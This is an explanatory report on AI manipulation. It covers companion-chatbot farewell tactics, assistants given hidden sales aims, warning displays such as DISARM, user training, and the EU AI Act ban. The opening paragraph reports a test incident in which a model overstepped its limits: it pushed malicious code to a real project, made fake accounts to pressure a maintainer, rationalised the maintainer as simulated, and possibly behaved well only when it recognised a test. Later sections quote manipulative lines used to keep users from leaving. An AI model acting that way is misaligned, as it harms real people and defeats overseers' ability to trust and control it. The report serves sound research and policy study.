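The Zurich team chose to deceive people, but a model can also invent identities without being told to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and some safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the model's 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, nobody had told the model to deceive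 people or told it not to, and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means. The model described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found its reasons for this invalid and suspect "motivated reasoning", in which it favoured conclusions that let it continue the task. In simulated replays, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. When they then asked the model directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but when it resumed the task it attacked every time. Newer Anthropic models did this far less, and the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped,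 while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

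## Companion apps and users who try to leave

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Their users can resist persuasion by leaving, which most persuasion experiments barely allow. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what the chatbots write when users say goodbye and whether those messages keep users talking.

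On three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and they did so more often after long conversations. Saying goodbye instead of just closing the app gives the chatbot a chance to reply as the company is about to lose the user's attention.

### Six kinds of reply

The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They took the farewells from a preset list and sent them from new accounts or in fresh chats, although the paper calls them "1,200 real farewells". The audit therefore shows how the apps respond to users with almost no conversation history.

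Two people coded the replies and rarely disagreed. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, an app built for mental health and wellbeing. The average of 37% excludes Flourish and would be 31% with it. Some press coverage, including Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap*, gives 43%.

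| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes grabbing the user's arm and adds, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
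| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a human host might say "Leaving already?" out of courtesy. Without that category, the average would fall to roughly a quarter of replies.

Other replies are harder to excuse. A chatbot that claims to exist only for the user misrepresents its own perspective. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas gives another example of a reply that plays on fear of missing out, where the chatbot says it has taken a selfie and would like to show it. The claim is false, and the user has to stay to see the picture.

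### How much longer people stayed

To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five tactics, assigned at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

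| Jessie's reply | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, is based on the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The increase is so large because people sent almost no messages after a friendly goodbye. In absolute terms, the difference was about three messages and 82 seconds.

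The program made participants say goodbye when their required time was up, so they had not decided to leave, and some may have been happy to go on. The comparison between groups is still fair because everyone got the same prompt, but the averages do not show that people stayed longer than they wanted to. The transcripts are better evidence of that. The researchers read 250 in which the participant replied at least once more, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving.

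A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The reply worked equally well after both, so its effect does not seem to require much rapport.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the conversation with Jessie, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read her reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues then estimated how much of the extra engagement each of these explained. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not help explain any of the extra engagement.

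The result for enjoyment is the most reliable because the experiment with 5- and 15-minute conditions supports it directly. People who got the fear-of-missing-out reply expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who got the neutral goodbye (around 57 out of 100 in both groups), but their curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher.

However, curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the effect. In that experiment it accounted for about 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages, which is less than a tenth of the total effect if that was close to the three or so messages in the first experiment. Much of the rest may come from the form of the reply. When someone says "one more thing", the obvious response is to ask what it is, even if you don't care. The researchers coded answers such as "Sure what is it?" as curiosity, but many could equally be politeness.

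Politeness was common in the transcripts, though it was not one of the four feelings measured. About 43% of the participants who kept writing answered politely, and 15% reacted negatively. Some offered to talk again later even after Jessie had described grabbing their arm; one suggested "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

People do the same with machines they have no emotional attachment to. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of conversations with voice agents, describes a man saying goodbye to a robot in French. When the robot asks whether he has to leave, he apologises and says he does. Participants in the Jessie experiment also knew they were talking to an AI, so the regular reminders of this that some companion chatbot bills require might not make leaving easier.

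### Arguing as a way of staying

Users who feel reactance when a chatbot tries to keep them could simply leave, but many first want to tell it that it cannot stop them. Their anger, normally a sign that persuasion is failing, can therefore prolong the conversation. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another told the chatbot, Jessie, that she was about to stop existing.

Counterarguing can protect a belief, but a user who wants to leave a conversation does better to say nothing, because even a good answer gives the chatbot another turn. Suppose Mira tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that she has never cared about it. She writes that this is unfair because she has talked to it all evening, and the chatbot asks why she is leaving.

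Anger mostly produced short bursts of this kind, which fits the finding that it raised the number of messages but not the time spent. The evidence for anger's role is weaker than the evidence that the replies worked, because participants rated their feelings after the conversation ended. Someone who had just spent a minute arguing with Jessie may have remembered being angrier than they were when her reply appeared.

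### Polite wording and boredom

A company can change how much reactance a chatbot provokes by changing its wording. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, blunt advice provoked more reactance than polite advice. They also tested a third style, "verbal leakage", in which the chatbot seems to let a criticism slip and then corrects itself. It might begin, "Um, so you're planning to skip all those healthy... options", then apologise and suggest a vegetable wrap.

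This style provoked reactance, but participants also found it more surprising, engaging and funny than the polite one. It was more persuasive than bluntness but less persuasive than politeness. A company that mainly wants people to keep talking may still prefer it to a polite but boring style, even if it annoys them a little.

The experiment used imaginary scenarios and scripted replies, so it cannot show that people would actually talk for longer. However, Cox and colleagues cite another experiment with thousands of voice agent users, in which adding filler words and interjections increased both engagement and compliance.

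A polite reply can still keep people talking. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is polite, and it kept people talking the longest. Only 4% of those who continued after it reacted negatively, compared with 33% after the restraint reply. The friendly goodbye was just as polite, but it gave people nothing to answer.

### What manipulation costs the company

In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 Americans a single exchange from an imaginary companion app and asked how they would react as users. After a neutral goodbye, intention to stop using the app averaged 46 out of 100. It averaged 74 after the restraint reply, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after emotional pressure. People who saw one of the last three replies were also more likely to say they would warn others about the app. Restraint and neglect made them more likely to think the company deserved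 to be sued.

The needier tactics seem to do the company more harm than good. In the Jessie experiment, emotional neglect kept users for about 26 more seconds but raised their intention to quit by 24 points. But fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, did not reliably increase the intention to quit or any other measured risk to the company, and premature exit increased only the belief that the company was liable. A company trying to avoid these risks would therefore have more reason to use subtler manipulation than to let people leave.

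De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing manipulation through fear of missing out. The problem may be slightly different, because readers in his team's own data rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them want to quit. Recognising the tactic may still help in the moment, since De Freitas (2026) writes in a webinar abstract that shares the paper's title that people who perceive an intention to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

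People's intentions towards an imaginary app are also a poor guide to what attached users would do. The Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) mentions an earlier study by De Freitas, which found that about half of Replika users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Those in such relationships have more to lose by leaving than someone reading about an imaginary app.

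### Breaking up with a companion

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When another woman tried to end things with a possessive character on Character.AI, the character replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

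Guilt did not explain the results of the Jessie experiment, where people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. It may matter much more in longer relationships like these. One participant described repeatedly swearing to her companion that she loved him, because he kept asking and said he didn't believe her.

In another case, when a woman quarrelled with her AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO, the character would block her and she would have to win it back. This quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. The company earned money from the quarrels, but that does not prove it designed them, since any long conversation would have reached the same limit.

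The interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, because the sample was small and a few participants had already posted publicly about their relationships. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, makes "ease of exit" a design principle.

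### Where the replies come from

Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold onto users tightly". Companies have a motive to design them this way, since they profit when people stay. But researchers can't determine what a company intended from chats or interviews, and De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the replies arise and whether designers know about them.

A company could instruct its chatbot to discourage goodbyes. Flourish, a wellbeing app, had no manipulative farewells, which suggests that they are avoidable, but one app is not enough to establish that the other companies chose them. Users also write some companions, including the one that threatened suicide, which was a user's version of a book character with a mental illness. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random, so part of the difference between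 apps may come from the characters.

Training could produce the same replies without anyone asking for them. If a company rewards a model for keeping people talking, the model will learn replies that do so, much as the reward model in the British political experiments favoured replies that shifted opinions. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, found that after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This may be only because romantic conversations are long anyway, but training on engagement could still reward a model for declaring love.

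A model might also be imitating people, who often protest when a friend is about to leave. This would best explain the mild "Leaving already?" replies. A person usually protests once and then lets the friend go. The audit recorded only one reply to each farewell, so it cannot show whether the chatbots would have accepted a second goodbye.

Companion models can become controlling even when they aren't instructed to retain users. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions, giving each only a description of its character and the conversation so far. The share of conversations with unsafe behaviour rose from 10% after one turn to 28% after seven. Even the safer models sometimes became controlling or manipulative. However, another model played the user and deliberately provoked such behaviour, and the percentages also include general harms such as hate speech.

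The audit gives some reason to doubt that companies carefully optimised their apps' replies to goodbyes. Fear of missing out was the most effective tactic and did little to put people off, but it appeared in only about 6% of replies on the five apps. Emotional neglect and restraint, which put people off most, together appeared about twice as often. A company that had run tests like those of De Freitas and colleagues would probably have chosen a different mix of tactics, unless users attached to its app react differently from strangers.

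*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites one established definition under which a design that manipulates users for the designer's benefit is a "dark pattern", whatever the designer intended. Regulators can therefore object to a manipulative reply without knowing whether it came from an instruction or from training. The source matters more for fixing the problem, because deleting an instruction will not remove a behavior that the model learned in training.

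Such habits can change quickly between models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general-purpose models for nine undesirable social behaviours, including flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation. Grok 3 failed 67% of the checks, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, failed 14%. The totals do not show how much of the improvement came from fewer attempts to prolong conversations, and most of the tests covered only a model's first reply. Repeating the farewell audit on current apps, with and without each company's instructions, would show how much of the behaviour comes from the underlying model.

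## Assistants with hidden aims, and warnings that expose them

A companion app that pleads with users to stay makes its aim fairly obvious, but an assistant that recommends a product may be trying to make a sale without the user knowing. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a hidden aim can shift people's choices. In the study, 233 people, roughly half English speakers and half Chinese speakers, discussed everyday decisions with GPT-4o.

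### A fitness tracker and a quarrel with a friend

Each participant worked through three scenarios. One group faced purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop), and the other faced emotional problems (low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work).

Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, the good option met the shopper's stated needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, an over-budget one with unnecessary features, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually push the total over budget. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was tackling the problem, and the others were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns,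 and rated them again.

Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. The neutral one was instructed to serve the user. The second had a hidden goal, set by instructions that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, including flattery, false urgency, guilt and fabricated information. The table shows how often people's top choice got worse or better.

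| Assistant | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The first two figures in the "Purchases: worse" column match Sabour and colleagues' detailed results, but their abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3%. "Worse" includes people who moved from one harmful option to another as well as those who gave up a good one.

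The list of tactics did not increase the share of harmful changes. With the list, people's liking for the hidden target was higher in the purchases (7.55 against 7.04 out of 10) and lower in the emotional scenarios (6.61 against 7.19), but both differences could be due to chance.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. This slightly overstates the result, because both manipulative assistants also received the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. A list of named tactics evidently adds little when an assistant is already looking for weaknesses. An assistant given only a sales target might do less harm.

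The assistant with the list rarely used fabricated information, which appeared in 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. Its most common tactic was to associate the option it was promoting with pleasant feelings, which it did in 30% of replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. Fact-checking would catch little of this, because a remark about how happy a fitness tracker will make someone contains little that can be shown to be false.

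Between 76% and 87% of people, depending on the group, called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of those whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal and none of those with the neutral assistant. In the emotional scenarios, under 10% did so in every group. The researchers did not ask about suspicion directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

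The stakes were also low. Participants chose unbranded, imaginary products for an imaginary shopper and spent no money. Someone buying a real weight-loss medicine might look up the seller, which these participants could not do.

### Seventeen tactics

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) drew up a longer list of 17 tactics in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, as part of a scheme called PUPPET. Smith and colleagues later used this list.

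| Family | Tactics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | Fear, guilt, shame, flattery, anger, hope, pity, and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) | "Are you sure that's really what you want?" |
| Attention and processing | Presenting an option as the default, framing it as a gain or loss, scarcity, and starting with a small request | "what about just trying the free trial?" |
| Social | Fear of falling behind others, authority, popularity, group loyalty and association with admired people | "This is a really popular trend on social media right now." |

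PUPPET separates whether an assistant is manipulating someone from whether its aim is good. For example, an assistant could secretly steer a lonely user towards depending on it, or towards healthier ways of coping.

Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and Britain discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. Some versions had a harmful hidden aim, some a beneficial one, and some none. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that people would move towards the harmful belief.

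The researchers then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Detecting a tactic in a reply is therefore weak evidence that it worked. But the main comparison left out the direction of the change, so a score could appear useless even if it predicted which way people moved.

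Asking a model to read the transcript and predict the person's new rating worked better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but the predictions were still too rough to use. GPT-4o's predictions were off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for always guessing "no change".

### How DISARM exposes a tactic

Smith and colleagues used a chat display called DISARM to try to protect people during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen says that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply. After a short tutorial, the user decides how much to look at.

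Suppose Mira asks a supplement shop's chatbot about magnesium, and the chatbot cites the Copenhagen trial. A small tag under the reply reads "social". If she opens it, the display highlights the words about the hospital, labels the tactic an appeal to authority and explains how it may be affecting her. It also shows the hidden aim, which here is to sell her something. A separate summary counts the tactics and aims across the conversation and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

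The display would not show Mira that the trial is invented, because a real trial would get the same tag if the chatbot cited it to impress her. She would know why the chatbot is trying to persuade her, which is a good reason to look the trial up, but she would still have to do that herself.

An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. Smith and colleagues tried it with 12 people, who rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, so the team replaced it with the summary, which stays closed unless the user wants it.

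### A difference of 12 points

In the main experiment, 488 Americans each talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 238 participants to see DISARM and 250 to see an ordinary chat window.

| | Average belief before | Average belief after | Shift towards the chatbot's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
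| Ordinary chat window | 37.5 | 52.8 | 15.3 |
| DISARM | 35.5 | 38.8 | 3.3 |

The headline result, a 78% smaller shift, comes from dividing the 12-point difference by 15.3. Adjusting for the topic of conversation gives a difference of 12.1 points, with a plausible range of 7.9 to 16.3. This is a large effect for a warning that did not tell people how to reply.

The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable than the 78% reduction. Participants chose from topics on which they had given some of their lowest ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. This would raise both groups' ratings equally, changing the percentage but not the difference. If it accounted for three points of each group's rise, the chatbot would have moved unwarned people by 12.3 points and warned people by 0.3, a 98% reduction.

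A more serious problem is that the display told people which way the chatbot was pushing them. Some may have kept their rating down to avoid looking gullible, even if the chatbot had persuaded them. A choice with a cost, such as paying for a product, would be a better test.

People's confidence in their own rating rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the warnings did not leave them more uncertain. The warnings did make people less inclined to act on the advice (an average of 3.2 on a seven-point scale with DISARM and 4.2 without) and less trusting of the chatbot's good intentions (3.5 with and 5.0 without).

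### What warned users wrote

The table breaks down the 16 kinds of response that Smith and colleagues found in the DISARM group's messages. A message could count as more than one kind, so the shares overlap.

| Group of responses | Share of messages | Kinds of response |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | Ordinary reply (38.8%), very short reply (10.1%) |
| Disputing the content | 28.4% | Questioning the reasoning (12.7%), saying it does not fit their own life or values (12.0%), giving a counterexample (3.9%), asking for sources or proof (1.1%) |
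| Redirecting the chatbot | 24.0% | Asking for specifics (11.8%), refusing a suggestion (6.6%), asking for other perspectives (5.5%), rejecting a style of argument (1.0%) |
| Showing feelings | 7.0% | Disbelief (5.4%), discomfort (1.0%), hostility (0.7%) |
| Confronting motives | 4.6% | Pointing out a pattern of bias (3.2%), asking whether it is manipulating them (1.1%), ordering it to stop (0.4%) |

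Ordinary replies are the most common type, but this does not mean that people ignored the warnings. The notice appeared only after the third reply, and conversations averaged about eight user messages, so at least a quarter of the messages came before any warning. It is also unclear whether DISARM made people argue more, because the researchers did not code the other group's messages.

Some categories also mix resistance with cooperation. The request "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs" counts as redirecting the chatbot, but it could come from a user who has accepted the advice and wants to act on it. A curt refusal such as "just declining" counts as no resistance.

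Users asked for sources or proof in only 21 messages. Even then, they asked the chatbot itself, and a manipulative chatbot could invent the proof. The consultants who questioned GPT-4's advice had a similar problem, because GPT-4 often responded with more figures.

People who put up less resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28). Disputing the content was associated with slightly smaller shifts, while confronting the chatbot's motives had no clear link with the direction of the shift. These associations don't show that resistance itself limited the shifts, because someone who already finds the advice unconvincing will both argue more and move less.

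### Warnings that could not be wrong

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan in which it chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim. DISARM's display showed the user what was in the plan, so the system did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to separate the effect of a warning from the accuracy of a detector. The experiment therefore shows what effect nearly perfect information about a chatbot's intentions can have.

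Outside the laboratory, a company with a hidden aim is unlikely to share its chatbot's plans. The display would then have to work from the text alone, which the researchers tried without success. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model given the same task agreed with each of them barely more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11). Similarly, two trained annotators in Shen and colleagues' study chose the same tactic for only 55% of replies.

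The tactics are hard to label partly because honest advisers use them too. A pharmacy chatbot that accurately reports medical guidelines appeals to authority, and a doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer appeals to fear. When such a reply is manipulative, the reason is often a hidden aim, which may not show in the wording.

The experiment did not test false alarms, because every chatbot in it was manipulative. The same warning on every chatbot would have been right about all 238. In ordinary use, most conversations may be harmless, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 18 of them but also flags 10% of the other 980. It would produce 98 false alarms, so about five in six of its warnings would be wrong. This hypothetical detector is far better than the one the researchers tried.

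It is also unclear whether DISARM made people distrust good advice, since no participant received any from an honest chatbot. The closest evidence comes from questions about AI assistants in general, which participants answered before the study and again after learning about the manipulation. Belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale in the DISARM group and by 0.06 in the other group. The declines on the other three questions did not differ reliably between the groups.

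Some of that loss of trust may be healthy. One of the questions was whether people would be comfortable acting on an assistant's advice without double-checking it, and most people probably should not be. The loss becomes harmful if people also stop believing advice they have checked.

A better experiment would include both honest and manipulative chatbots, and some incorrect warnings. It could also test the parts of DISARM separately. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label showing the chatbot's persuasive instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect without highlighting any tactics, so simply stating the aim might provide much of DISARM's benefit.

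### Playing the part of a language model

Training people beforehand avoids the need to detect manipulation in each reply, but it can reduce persuasion without improving judgement. Suppose a person follows 60 of 100 honest recommendations and 50 of 100 manipulative ones. If training lowers these numbers to 40 and 30, manipulation works less often, but the person is no better at telling the two apart and follows 20 fewer honest recommendations.

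Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and then choose which of two answers would earn the higher reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes or use emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

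Afterwards, the 274 participants each talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from them for no particular cause, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting "featured" hotels. Across the three chatbots, the odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after LLMimic than after the video (odds ratio 0.58).

Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no, so 42% lower odds does not mean 42% fewer people were persuaded. If half the video group had agreed, the odds would be 1, and an odds ratio of 0.58 would mean that about 37% of the LLMimic group agreed. The plausible range for the ratio, 0.35 to 0.96, would put that share between 26% and 49%. The tutorial probably helped people resist, but the benefit could be very small.

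Success rates fell for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for a real charity. Fan and colleagues accept that this looks like general resistance to persuasion, whether manipulative or legitimate. They also see some signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done LLMimic gave more to charity than the video group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61).

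These averages are weak evidence. They leave out everyone who refused, and only about a third of the video group, probably a dozen or so people, paid the chatbot with no cause. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands.

The other sign is even harder to interpret. People who had done LLMimic rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did (6.2 against 5.3). Fan and colleagues take this to mean that people could still recognise ethical persuasion. But the LLMimic group may have been wrong to trust the chatbot more, because it was steering people towards featured hotels, and the researchers coded 15% of its sentences as using scarcity and 23% as using biased information.

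How the tutorial worked is also unclear. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted. The examples of manipulation may simply have put people on their guard, as a forewarning would. If so, the effect could fade, and the researchers measured it only in the same session as the tutorial.

### Practising against a weaker argument

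Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built Forty, a GPT-4o chatbot that inoculates people by having them practise answering weak arguments in a debate. Unlike a standard leaflet, it could adapt to each person's views.

The 65 participants took four short lessons, each about a different true health claim. In each lesson, they first rated how certain they were of the claim. They then debated Forty, did a written exercise in refuting misinformation, read about the topic, or did no preparation, and rated their certainty again. Finally, they read a persuasive five-paragraph article that misused citations to attack the claim, and rated their certainty a third time.

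People resisted the article better after debating with Forty than after reading or writing, once the researchers adjusted for how easily each person was swayed to begin with. Szabó and colleagues call the advantage over the older methods "nuanced". The experiment may have understated the benefit, because the article came straight after the practice and inoculation usually works better after a delay.

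The attack was a fixed article, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot, which can drop an argument that the user has practised answering and try another. None of the experiments here had people practise with one chatbot and then face a manipulative one, which is the combination that matters most for AI persuasion.

The experiment also cannot show that people became better at recognising bad arguments. Every article attacked a true claim, so someone who refused to believe anything they read would have got a perfect score. A fairer test would include people who start out wrong and then read an accurate correction. Feedback on an adviser's past answers comes closer to teaching people to tell good advice from bad, because in Jones and colleagues' experiments it lowered trust in bad advisers and probably raised trust in good ones.

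Inoculation could also protect a false belief if whoever writes the lesson chooses a false claim to defend. For example, if Forty had helped believers in a conspiracy theory practise answering weak objections, they might have become harder for DebunkBot to persuade.

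## What the law and AI developers forbid

Anyone writing a rule against manipulation has to decide whether manipulation is wrong only when it has bad results, or also when it leads someone to a true belief or a good choice. Suppose Jonas, the consultant, smokes, and a health insurer's chatbot tells him about an invented 2022 trial in which smokers his age lost half their lung capacity within three years. Jonas believes it, quits and lives longer.

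El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harms of outcome, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, from harms of process, which come from how they were persuaded. Jonas suffered a harm of process because he made a decision about his own body based on evidence that did not exist, even though quitting did him no harm of outcome. Honest persuasion can still cause a harm of outcome, as in their example of a person who develops an eating disorder after an AI gives them sound reasons to eat more healthily.

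They hold that manipulation is wrong in itself, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. An invented story might be justified if it stops someone from taking an overdose until help arrives. Inventing one for Jonas is harder to justify, since the truth about smoking is alarming enough.

Regulating the process of persuasion is also more practical than regulating its outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that advice to count calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. A developer can't foresee every such outcome, but it can check whether its chatbot invents clinical trials.

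### The case for beneficial persuasion

People often want a chatbot to persuade them. They sign up for coaching and weight-loss programmes partly because they expect someone to push them. A rule against all persuasion would also forbid DebunkBot, which changed minds with claims that a fact-checker found almost entirely true.

This is a good argument for allowing honest pressure towards a goal the user has chosen, but it does not easily justify lies. Jonas may have asked the chatbot to nag him about cigarettes, but he did not ask for fake trials. If he looks this one up and finds nothing, he may start to doubt the real evidence as well. Whoever decides that a lie is good for him may also be wrong.

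Consent can matter more for techniques that involve no lie. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. The Commission does not consider this manipulative if users are told about the techniques and freely agree to them.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

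Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban applies only when a system both influences people in a harmful way and leads to a harmful outcome, so it does not cover a lie that leads to a good choice. The European Commission lists four conditions, and a case must meet all of them to fall under the ban.

The simplest condition for the ban is that someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore covers both the company that provides a chatbot and a business that deploys it.

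For the ban to apply, the system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or weaknesses in ways that undermine free choice, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. The ban can apply even if people notice the attempt but cannot resist it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that the European Parliament pushed to add the other two.

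The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques can apply even when no human intended the manipulation. Under the Commission's guidelines, it covers systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback that rewarded manipulation. This matters for companion apps, because outsiders rarely know whether a reply pressing the user to stay came from an instruction or from training.

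Ordinary hallucination may fall outside the ban. The Commission is more willing to excuse it if the provider has warned users about the system's limits, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. The provider of a health-advice chatbot like Mira's would therefore have a weaker excuse than the provider of a chatbot that invents a film review.

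The technique must also materially distort behaviour, or be intended to. A technique does this when it substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider an average member of the affected group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation was highly personalised. They can act before the distortion happens if it is likely enough.

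Finally, what the person does as a result must seriously harm them or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators weigh how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent it.

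Whether the ban applies depends heavily on harm, as one of the Commission's examples shows. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and they suffer some stress and discomfort. The Commission says the ban does not cover this because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. Jonas's chatbot would probably be allowed for the same reason, although El-Sayed and colleagues would still count a harm of process in both cases.

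A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), the new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

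### An invented study and a guilty goodbye

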